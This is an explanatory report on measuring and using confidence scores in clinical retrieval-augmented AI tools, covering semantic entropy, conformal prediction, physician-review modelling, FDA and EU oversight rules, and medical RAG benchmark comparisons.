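Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the answers had split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the most common answer would still have a 70% share, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 nats because the other three answers would all differ in meaning.

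To convert an entropy of 0.80 into a percentage, a developer has to grade a set of answers and find out how often those with an entropy near 0.80 are right. The entropy describes the question rather than the answer on the screen, which could be one that differed in meaning from all the other sampled answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including biomedical questions. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models date from 2023 and answered without source passages, so the result may not hold for a clinical RAG tool.

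Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one reported example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The same could happen with two cefepime answers that give the same dose but differ in a remark about monitoring.

The calculation takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reports that ten samples require 11 generations and 45 comparisons of meaning. A long answer needs far more, because Farquhar and colleagues split it into single claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generate three new answers to every question. A paragraph with eight claims and two questions per claim would need 48 new answers, and the physician would have to wait for them.

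A more serious weakness is that a model scores as certain when it makes the same mistake every time. If all ten answers recommend 6,000 mg a day, they form one group with *p* = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. It would also be zero if all ten gave the correct dose. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C, a protein variant, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. A misconception that the model learned from its training text does not produce this kind of variation.

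Retrieval can also make a model's answers consistently wrong. If the search returns the dose table for healthy kidneys, that table goes into all ten prompts, and the model may copy the same dose ten times. Rewording the question and searching again for each sample might expose the problem, but would require ten searches.

### Other models and trained checkers

Asking different models can catch a mistake that one model makes consistently. A tool could send the cefepime question to three models from different developers and count how many give the same dose. This requires three generations and a comparison. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand.

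However, the three models aren't independent, because developers train them on much of the same text, and in a RAG tool all three would receive the same passages. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document could turn correct answers from Llama, Qwen and GPT-5.5 models into wrong ones. Three models with the same obsolete guideline in their prompts could easily agree on its dose. Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when each model runs its own search over a different collection.

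A trained checker learns from graded answers instead. The developer collects questions, has the model answer them, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict the mark from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while generating the answer. Each check then takes almost no extra computation, but someone has to grade the training answers, and the checker needs access to the model's internals. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, such a checker also performed worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. A checker trained on exam questions might therefore be little help in judging answers about antibiotic doses in kidney failure.

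*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as entropy over single tokens. It describes a probe that reduces this computation by estimating semantic entropy from the hidden state, without generating more answers. Since the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it should also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

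### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a score, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A developer who wants 90% coverage could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, the calibration set.
2. For each question, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gives the right answer. A high number means the model did badly.
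3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

With *n* calibration questions and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest number (the brackets mean rounding up), and the guarantee is:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

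This holds because, if nothing distinguishes the new question from the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The model doesn't have to be good or well calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that any of the 100 questions could equally well have been the new one. This assumption fails when a hospital changes its guideline, when a developer updates the model, or when a tool calibrated on clinic questions is used in intensive care.

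Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions. If nine questions in ten are routine and their sets contain the right answer 94% of the time, coverage for the remaining tenth can be as low as 54%. The woman with no urine output probably belongs to that tenth. Calibrating separately on similar patients would help if a hospital could find enough of them.

Conformal prediction needs little computation once the calibration set exists, but it requires a list of candidate answers. An exam question comes with that list, but for a free-text dose the tool has to generate the candidates first. If the right dose isn't among them, no threshold can put it in the set. When the method works, the physician can see which part of the answer is in doubt, which a score of 70% doesn't show. For example, a set containing "every 24 hours" and "every 12 hours" shows that the interval is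 uncertain.

### How retrieved text can raise confidence without raising accuracy

A model is more likely to generate a dose that appears in its prompt. The dose's token probability rises, repeated answers converge and semantic entropy falls, whether or not the passage applies to the patient. In the formula from Lewis and colleagues, the score then reflects p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and the passage, which doesn't account for doubt about the passage itself. If the retrieved table has a 60% chance of applying to this woman and the model copies its dose with a probability of 98%, the display could show 98% when the chance of a right dose is closer to 59%.

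*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) tested how models responded when three documents from unrelated questions were placed before each of 2,206 medical multiple-choice questions. With these documents added, the average probability that Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model gave its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its accuracy stayed at 52%. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, that probability rose from 0.53 to 0.62 and accuracy fell from 60% to 46%. Other models didn't react this way. Llama 2's average probability for wrong answers, for example, stayed at 0.38. The paper concludes that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence and that Phi and Qwen can distinguish useful documents from useless ones, but these conclusions are hard to reconcile with the Phi and Qwen results.

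Irrelevant passages can also raise the confidence percentage a model states. Liu and colleagues gave small open models a passage with the answer to a general-knowledge question, then added two unhelpful passages. When the extra passages were irrelevant, the models' average stated confidence rose and the AUROC fell by 9% for one model and 16% for another. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, calibration error rose by roughly a third but stated confidence stayed about the same, so it gave little warning of conflicting evidence, which is when a clinician would most want one.

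Relevant documents have a milder version of this effect. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looks only at questions that models answered correctly both with and without documents, so accuracy could not change. Adding documents significantly raised the probability of the answer in seven of 12 combinations of model and question set. Higher confidence in correct answers is desirable, but part of the score then reflects the presence of a document.

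Semantic entropy can also change in the wrong direction after retrieval. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) sets out rules for how uncertainty should change after retrieval. In the cases it labels "negatively changed", where uncertainty should rise, semantic entropy fell in all nine comparisons.

Some studies find the opposite. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents lowered both accuracy and certainty on two of three question sets. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that confidence became more diffuse when none of the passages helped, but calibration still got worse. A single helpful passage among ten restored it. Whether unhelpful passages raise or lower confidence seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer has to test calibration on the finished tool, including on searches that fail, and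 not only on the model alone.

Training can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage before answering and stating a confidence, and calibration improved on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets. They also trained the models to answer from memory when passages contradict each other, as if nothing had been retrieved. This rule is reasonable for trivia questions with fabricated contradictions, but in medicine the passages may disagree because a new trial overturned the old advice, and the model's memory may still contain that advice.

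## What the combination with human review should achieve

Physicians rarely have time to open every citation behind every answer, so they check some answers and trust the rest. A confidence score helps if it directs their checks towards incorrect answers. A simple model illustrates how much it can help. All numbers in the model and its later variations are hypothetical.

Suppose a clinical RAG tool gives 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong. It flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones as "low confidence." Physicians check 80% of the flagged answers and 20% of the others. When they check a wrong answer, they catch the error 70% of the time.

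| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Right answers | 138 | 782 | 920 |
| Answers checked | 149 | 163 | 312 |
| Wrong answers checked | 38.4 | 6.4 | 44.8 |
| Errors caught | 26.9 | 4.5 | 31.4 |

About 49 errors remain. Of the 186 flagged answers, 26% are wrong, more than three times the error rate among all answers. If physicians spread the same 312 checks at random, they would check about 25 wrong answers, catch 17 of the errors and leave 63. The flag therefore prevents about 14 more errors than random checking, with the same number of checks. More than half of the remaining errors are in answers that were neither flagged nor checked.

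A worse score might flag only 20% of the wrong answers and still flag 15% of the right ones. About 62 errors would then remain, compared with 64 after the same number of random checks, so the score would add almost no benefit. Physicians might not notice, because they would still see 154 flags.

Physicians may also be reassured when an answer isn't flagged. If they check only 5% of unflagged answers, about 52 errors remain with the good score and 69 with the poor one. With the good score, that means three more errors but 122 fewer checks, which a busy hospital might accept. With the poor score, physicians would have done better to ignore the flags and keep making their 292 checks at random.

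### The general formula

Let *W* be the number of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that get a flag, and *f* the share of right answers that get one. Physicians check a share *a* of flagged answers and *b* of unflagged ones, and catch a share *k* of the errors they check. The number of errors that remain is:

R = W × [1 − k(sa + (1 − s)b)]

The term sa + (1 − s)b is the share of wrong answers that physicians check, which was 56% in the first example. With random checks, that share would equal the share of all answers they check, which was 31%. Taking the difference and simplifying gives the number of errors the flag prevents, where *e* is the tool's overall error rate:

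errors prevented = W × k × (1 − e) × (s − f) × (a − b)

For the first example, this is 80 × 0.7 × 0.92 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 13.9. Because the terms multiply, the benefit is zero if any of them is zero. This happens if the score flags right and wrong answers equally often (*s* = *f*), if physicians check flagged and unflagged answers equally often (*a* = *b*), or if they can't recognise an error when they look at it (*k* = 0).

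The formula holds the number of checks constant, but a new flag may change how much physicians check. Errors fall only if sa + (1 − s)b exceeds the share of answers that physicians checked before. For the poor score, this sum is 20% when physicians check 5% of unflagged answers. A hospital whose physicians used to check 30% of answers would therefore have more errors after adding that score.

Checking can also introduce errors, which the formula leaves out. In the first example, physicians check 267 correct answers. If they wrongly change 5% of those, they add 13 errors, and the total rises from 49 to 62.

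### Where to set the threshold

The developer decides how low the confidence must be before a flag appears. A higher cut-off catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. Suppose physicians have time for 150 checks per 1,000 answers. They check flagged answers first and spread any remaining checks over the rest:

| Flagging rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Total flags | Errors remaining |
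|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 30% | 3% | 52 | 59 |
| Moderate | 60% | 15% | 186 | 53 |
| Generous | 85% | 45% | 482 | 65 |

The generous rule flags the most wrong answers but also leaves the most errors uncorrected, because physicians check fewer than a third of the answers it flags. If the score ranks answers well, the best threshold flags about as many answers as physicians have time to check. The best threshold therefore depends on staffing as well as on the model, and a developer can't choose it from benchmark results alone.

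The threshold should also depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose avoiding one wrong cefepime dose is worth the time of 50 checks. If checks catch 70% of errors, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 / (0.7 × 50), or about 3%. If avoiding an error in a low-stakes answer is worth only five checks, the threshold is about 29%. These thresholds can be applied to the model's confidence scores only if the scores are calibrated, so that an answer marked 95% has a 5% chance of being wrong. A physician should then check that answer if it concerns the cefepime dose and could skip the check if the stakes are low.

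### False alarms and warning fatigue

In the first example, about three in four flags are false alarms. People who see many false alarms may stop responding to alarms, a problem called warning fatigue. If physicians ended up checking only 30% of flagged answers, about 65 errors would remain instead of 49, even though the score was the same.

Improving the model can make the flags less informative. Suppose the tool's error rate falls from 8% to 2%, and the score still flags 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 159 are flagged and only 12 of those are wrong, so a physician has to check about 13 flagged answers to find one error. Fewer errors reach patients, but the flags are easier to dismiss. To keep the flags as informative as before, the developer would have to flag a much smaller share of right answers as the model improves.

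### Errors that the score and the physician share

In the model, physicians are assumed to catch 70% of the errors they check, whatever the cause. This is optimistic when the same bad source misleads both the language model and the physician. For example, the confidence score, the citation and the physician's check can appear to confirm each other when all three rest on the dose table for healthy kidneys.

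If 20 of the 80 errors were of this kind and physicians never caught them, checking all 1,000 answers would leave 38 errors rather than 24. To catch those 20, physicians need something the tool didn't use, such as a different reference, a pharmacist or their own knowledge of the patient.

Checks also take time. At three minutes each, the 312 checks in the first example would take almost 16 hours. A physician who asked 20 questions a day would spend about 19 minutes a day checking, which is feasible in some jobs but not during a night shift in intensive care. Rushed checks might catch far fewer than 70% of errors and still be logged as checks by the tool.

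### What to do with a doubtful answer

A tool can do more with low confidence than show a warning. It can require a check before the physician continues, withhold the answer (abstention) or refer the case to a specialist. The table applies these designs to the good score from the first example, with physicians still checking 20% of unflagged answers:

| Design | Hypothetical assumption | Errors remaining |
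|---|---|---|
| Show a warning | Physicians check 80% of flagged answers | 49 |
| Require a check | They check all of them | 42 |
| Abstain | They look up the 186 answers elsewhere and get 10% wrong | 46 |
| Refer | A specialist reviews all 186 and catches 90% of errors | 32 |

Making checks compulsory adds only 37 of them, but people can learn to click through a compulsory screen. If the catch rate on flagged answers fell below 56%, compulsory checks would do worse than the plain warning.

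Abstention removes 48 wrong answers along with 138 right ones. Physicians must then find those answers another way, and abstention beats the warning only if they get fewer than about 11% of the withheld questions wrong. These questions are probably harder than average. How often actual products decline to answer has to be measured separately.

Referral does best in the table because it assumes a better checker who has enough time. But it would send the specialist 186 cases per 1,000 answers, and a woman with an infection and failing kidneys can't wait long for her antibiotic. A tool could combine the designs by warning about most of the doubtful answers and referring only those where a mistake could do serious harm.

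*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that refers uncertain cases to an expert. A classifier uses the patient's symptoms and vital signs to predict one of 24 diseases. The system measures uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the classifier several times, each time with a random part switched off, and measuring how much the results vary. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the system refers the case and proposes no treatment. Otherwise it retrieves similar conversations between doctors and patients, and a small language model writes a treatment plan. Rule-based filters then check the plan for inappropriate antibiotics and drug interactions.

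The system flagged 18% of cases for review, about the same share as the hypothetical tool. But its classifier got only five of 240 test cases wrong. If the 18% refers to those cases, about 43 went to an expert and at least 38 of them were false alarms. Hasan and colleagues do not report how many of the five errors the system flagged, so it is unclear whether referral would have prevented any of them.

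The flag also covers only the diagnosis, not the treatment plan. In one of the paper's sample cases, a 25-year-old man is vomiting blood, and CLIN-LLM diagnoses a peptic ulcer. The printed plan for his structured record proposes follow-up in four to six weeks and doesn't mention urgent care for the bleeding. When the researchers entered a similar complaint as ordinary sentences, the plan did include urgent care. Clinician reviewers rated both plans appropriate. Vomiting blood needs urgent assessment, so leaving out urgent care looks like an error that neither the system nor the reviewers caught.

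Clinicians rated the system's output, but the tests took place in a simulated interface, not in patient care. The paper mentions that hospital pilots are under way but gives no results from them.

### The US rule on independent review

A version of this idea helps decide which software the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the software that the FDA regulates "device" software and the exempt software "non-device" software.

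To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

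Citations help to meet the fourth condition, but according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA also recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the software works and how the maker validated it, and show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations don't include a confidence score.

In one of the guidance's examples, software that lists treatments for patients with end-stage kidney disease qualifies partly because it shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and reports any missing input. A program that ranks depression treatments fails the condition because users can't see the full studies and the program doesn't identify which studies best match the patient. By that reasoning, three citations beside the cefepime dose might not be enough if the tool doesn't show whether any of them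 covers a patient who passes no urine.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias. The cefepime case is hard to classify because the FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device, but does not intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, provided the software meets the other conditions.

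The current version of the guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. According to National Law Review, the January changes moved most of the discussion of urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The guidance is not legally binding, but the four conditions are part of the statute.

The fourth condition is meant to make a good catch rate, *k* in the formula, possible. It does not require physicians to check any particular share of answers, so software can qualify even if most of its users never open a source. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not ask for a measured reduction in errors. Because the FDA does not review exempt software as a device, safety depends more on the physician's own review.

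### The EU duty of human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

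Awareness of automation bias does not change any term in the formula unless it leads physicians to check more answers, particularly unflagged ones, or to check them more carefully. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, arguing that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the hospital decides how many patients each physician sees, and therefore how much time the physician has to check answers.

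The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The second date applies to a clinical RAG tool that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment.

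Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to devices.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a possible exception, a mechanism that lets the Commission limit the AI Act where another law has equivalent requirements for AI. The Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties for devices begin, to adopt the act that clarifies these rules. Developers may therefore have to design their oversight features before they know exactly which rules will apply.

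A separate reform of the device rules could change the legal requirements again. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the device rules and the AI Act. The Commission would write tailored rules for AI devices, and health institutions would have rules on human oversight of high-risk ones. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee's position is not law, and Article 14 is still due to apply to high-risk medical devices from August 2028.

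## Benchmark tests of whether retrieval reduces errors

The most direct test of retrieval is to give a model the same questions with and without a search step. If nothing else changes, any difference in the answers comes from the search and the passages it adds. Two recent tests of this kind had nearly opposite results.

### A test in which retrieval made answers slightly worse

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half were real questions from patients, and half were cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search covered PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference, and put the 16 closest passages into the prompt. Each question came with a list of "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer needs. For the cefepime case, one such statement might be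 that the usual dose doesn't apply to a patient who passes no urine.

Eighteen medical experts graded each stage. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and all 16 together covered only 33% of the must-have statements. The models also used the passages poorly. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, compared with the 22% expected from random selection, but it cited only about half of the relevant passages in its prompt. Of the passages Llama cited, 43% were relevant, but it cited only 28% of the relevant passages in its prompt.

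GPT-4o's answers were up to 6% less factual with retrieval, and Llama's were more than 5% less complete. Irrelevant passages seem to be part of the cause, since Llama's answers were more than 8% less factual when it cited them than when it cited relevant ones. That comparison isn't conclusive, because questions on which the search fails may also be harder to answer.

The study's 80,502 expert annotations make it look more precise than it is. About 57,000 of them record whether a passage matches a statement or a citation. The comparison of answers uses 200 questions, and experts who graded the same statements agreed only moderately on which were factual (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A drop of a few per cent is weak evidence that retrieval does harm, though it is better evidence that a standard pipeline brought no benefit.

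Kim and colleagues then tested their recommended fixes, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the query, on five sets of medical questions. With both fixes, Llama's score rose by 12% on MedMCQA and 8.2% on MedXpertQA, two of the harder sets, and GPT-4o's rose by 3.4% and 6.6%. Much of the problem was therefore probably in the search. However, these are scores on multiple-choice exams, which don't test for all the ways a written answer can fail.

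### A test in which hallucinations nearly disappeared

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 50 questions, with and without access to a single document, the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. The retrieval pipeline merged keyword and embedding searches, reranked the top 20 passages and put the best five in the prompt. The search worked well on this small collection, with a recall of 92% for the top five passages.

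A language model then scored the answers without labels showing which ones used retrieval. By its count, the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Hallucinations became rarer in all five models, but accuracy improved significantly only in the three weaker ones, Mistral, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. GPT-5 and DeepSeek could apparently give most of the main points without the guideline, but they also added false details.

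Three clinicians trained in oral and maxillofacial surgery also graded the answers. The researchers deleted citations and other clues to hide which answers came from retrieval, but 98.5% of the clinicians' 1,498 guesses about this were right. Expectations may well have influenced the grades, because the average for one retrieval product rose from 3.80 in the first round of grading to 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely on the retrieval logs and the automated judge, and treat the clinicians' similar result (a gain of 0.61 points) as supporting evidence.

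Those measures have weaknesses too. In the logs, the grounding of citations in retrieved text rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, but the starting figure had to be 0% because a model without retrieval has no retrieved text to cite. The judge's scores closely tracked the clinicians' (rank correlation 0.81), but if clinicians can recognise an answer written from the guideline, a language model probably can too.

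A more serious problem is that the answer key came from the same guideline that the system searched. Of the 50 questions, 22 asked for facts in the guideline and 17 asked about its evidence grades or the strength of its recommendations. Only 11 asked for a clinical decision or presented a case. The prompt also told every model to give recommendation grades where possible, which encourages a model without the guideline to guess. The clinicians counted any claim that contradicted the answer key as a hallucination. If the judge used a similar definition, much of the original 42% may be mistakes about what one German document recommends. The fall to 4% shows that models can accurately report what a short, trusted document says when asked about it.

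### When retrieval should help

The two tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Kim and colleagues | Vollmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines | One guideline, also the source of the answer key |
| Questions | Patients' questions and exam-style cases | Mostly the guideline's own facts and grades |
| Search | 16 passages covered 33% of the must-have statements | Recall of 92% with five passages |
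| Models | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three weaker models |
| Effect of retrieval | Factuality down by up to 6% | Judged hallucination down from 42% to 4% |

A simple calculation shows how the quality of the search and the strength of the model combine. Let *h* be the share of questions for which the search finds useful passages. If the model's error rate is *u* with useful passages and *v* with useless ones, then:

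error rate with retrieval = h × u + (1 − h) × v

Suppose a weaker model gets 40% of questions wrong without retrieval and a stronger one gets 8% wrong. Useful passages bring both down to 5%, and useless passages add five percentage points to whatever the model's error rate was. These numbers are hypothetical:

| | No retrieval | Useful passages for 30% of questions | Useful passages for 90% of questions |
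|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 33% | 9% |
| Stronger model | 8% | 10.6% | 5.8% |

Retrieval improves the weaker model's accuracy when the search succeeds on more than 12.5% of questions. The threshold for the stronger model is 62.5%, because a good passage raises its accuracy by less than the weaker model's, while a bad passage lowers both equally. This is consistent with the guideline test, in which the weaker models gained the most accuracy, and with the drop in GPT-4o's factuality when the search was poor. It is less consistent with the Llama result, since Llama is a weak model and did not benefit. Irrelevant passages may lower the accuracy of a model that small by more than five points.

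The first test is a limited guide to current products because both of its models date from 2024. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 29 papers on medical RAG published up to August 2025, and more than 65% used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Newer models have less to gain from retrieval on common questions. They may also be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but in the stress test by Ahmed and colleagues, one outdated document still overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers.

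Across the wider literature, retrieval has a positive but modest effect on average. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of biomedical studies that found a pooled effect of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If this figure is an odds ratio, it would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to about 76%. The average combines good searches with bad ones, so it is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform.

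### General-purpose models against clinical tools

Clinicians usually choose between products such as OpenEvidence and ChatGPT, which differ in their base models, instructions and layout as well as their search. Few can choose whether the same model uses retrieval.

*Nature Medicine* published a comparison of such products in June under the title *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria from physicians. They also collected 100 queries that clinicians at the New York hospital system NYU Langone had typed into its own GPT chatbot during routine care. Google's AI Overview, the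 summary that appears above search results, took part only in this last test. The table combines figures from the study's published *Peer Review File* and from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
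| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers there by majority vote, including their own. After a reviewer objected that this was circular, Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the clinicians' queries as their main evidence.

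Twelve clinicians, three per answer, graded the answers to those queries for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had produced them. Agreement on individual answers was low, although the scores rarely differed by more than a point. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84.

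The general models' lead does not clearly extend to safety. The clinicians also flagged answers that contained harmful content or hallucinations, and neither rate differed significantly between systems. Since the study did not assess citations, the hallucination flags probably concern false content rather than unsupported claims. These events are also rare, and 100 answers are too few to reliably distinguish a system that gives harmful advice 3% of the time from one that does so 1% of the time, because they would produce about three harmful answers and one, respectively.

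UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 6% for Google and 1 to 3% for the others. A refusal may be safer than a guess, and its effect on UpToDate's average of 3.17 depends on how the graders scored it. If every refusal got the lowest score of 1, the answers UpToDate did give averaged 3.68, above Gemini's overall score. If the average leaves refusals out, those answers averaged 3.17.

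The study is limited as a measure of retrieval because Vishwanath and colleagues gave the general models search tools in every run, so the clinical tools were compared with other systems that could retrieve. The results suggest that a specialised medical product did not beat a strong general model with search, but they don't show how well either would have done without search.

### The NOHARM benchmark

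Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *First, do NOHARM*. In the July 2026 version, four clinical RAG tools outperformed the leading general models. The benchmark has 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a generalist physician asked a specialist for advice. Each case also has ten variants, with changes to details that should not affect the advice.

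Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Language models then matched each written answer to these ratings, and their matches agreed with physicians' matches about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

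The main score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of needed actions that the answer contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the woman in the cefepime case needs an adjusted dose (24), an urgent call to a kidney specialist about dialysis (24) and monitoring of her drug level (8). An answer that recommends the right dose and the monitoring but omits the call has a precision of 100%, because everything in it is appropriate. Its recall is 32/56, or 57%, and its F1 is 0.73.

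Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst model's rate was only about a third lower.

These percentages do not estimate how many patients would be harmed. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange anyway. But the same grader scored every system, so its strictness alone doesn't explain why the clinical tools did better.

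### Why the two comparisons disagree

The studies tested different products on different tasks at different times:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exam questions, HealthBench prompts, clinicians' queries | Full management plans for specialist consultations |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | Four clinical RAG tools |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API |
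| Search in general models | On | Not stated in the methods |
| Testing dates | September 2025 to February 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Ahead overall | General models | Clinical tools |

The general models in NOHARM probably ran without search. This would matter a great deal, because the benchmark would then have compared tools with retrieval against models without it. Wu and colleagues describe the prompts and the route of access but not the search settings. The public instructions in the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, from ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, describe each request as a prompt followed by a case and don't mention search either. Models that researchers reach through an API, a direct connection between programs, usually search only if someone turns the feature on.

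Even then, the result would not show the effect of retrieval alone, because the products also differ in their instructions. Wu and colleagues tested each system with no added instructions and with prompts that asked for complete recommendations. The prompts improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, probably because the companies had already built in similar instructions. A general model without such a prompt is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to sources. The clinical tools stayed ahead as a group under every prompt, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their remaining lead comes from search.

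Differences in how the products were accessed probably explain part of the conflict. Vishwanath and colleagues typed queries to the clinical tools into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits can affect the answers, but reached the general models through APIs. A reviewer called the comparison unfair. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools had no public API, and that trimming every answer to the same length would hide real differences in usability. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested some products both ways, and each scored lower by hand than through its API, which is some evidence that the access method matters. But the manual tests were run up to two months earlier, so product updates could account for some of the gap.

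Timing also affects the first study. Its researchers tested the clinical tools on MedQA and HealthBench in September and November 2025 but tested the general models in February 2026, after several more months of development. They tested all six systems on the clinicians' queries in February, and the general models still led.

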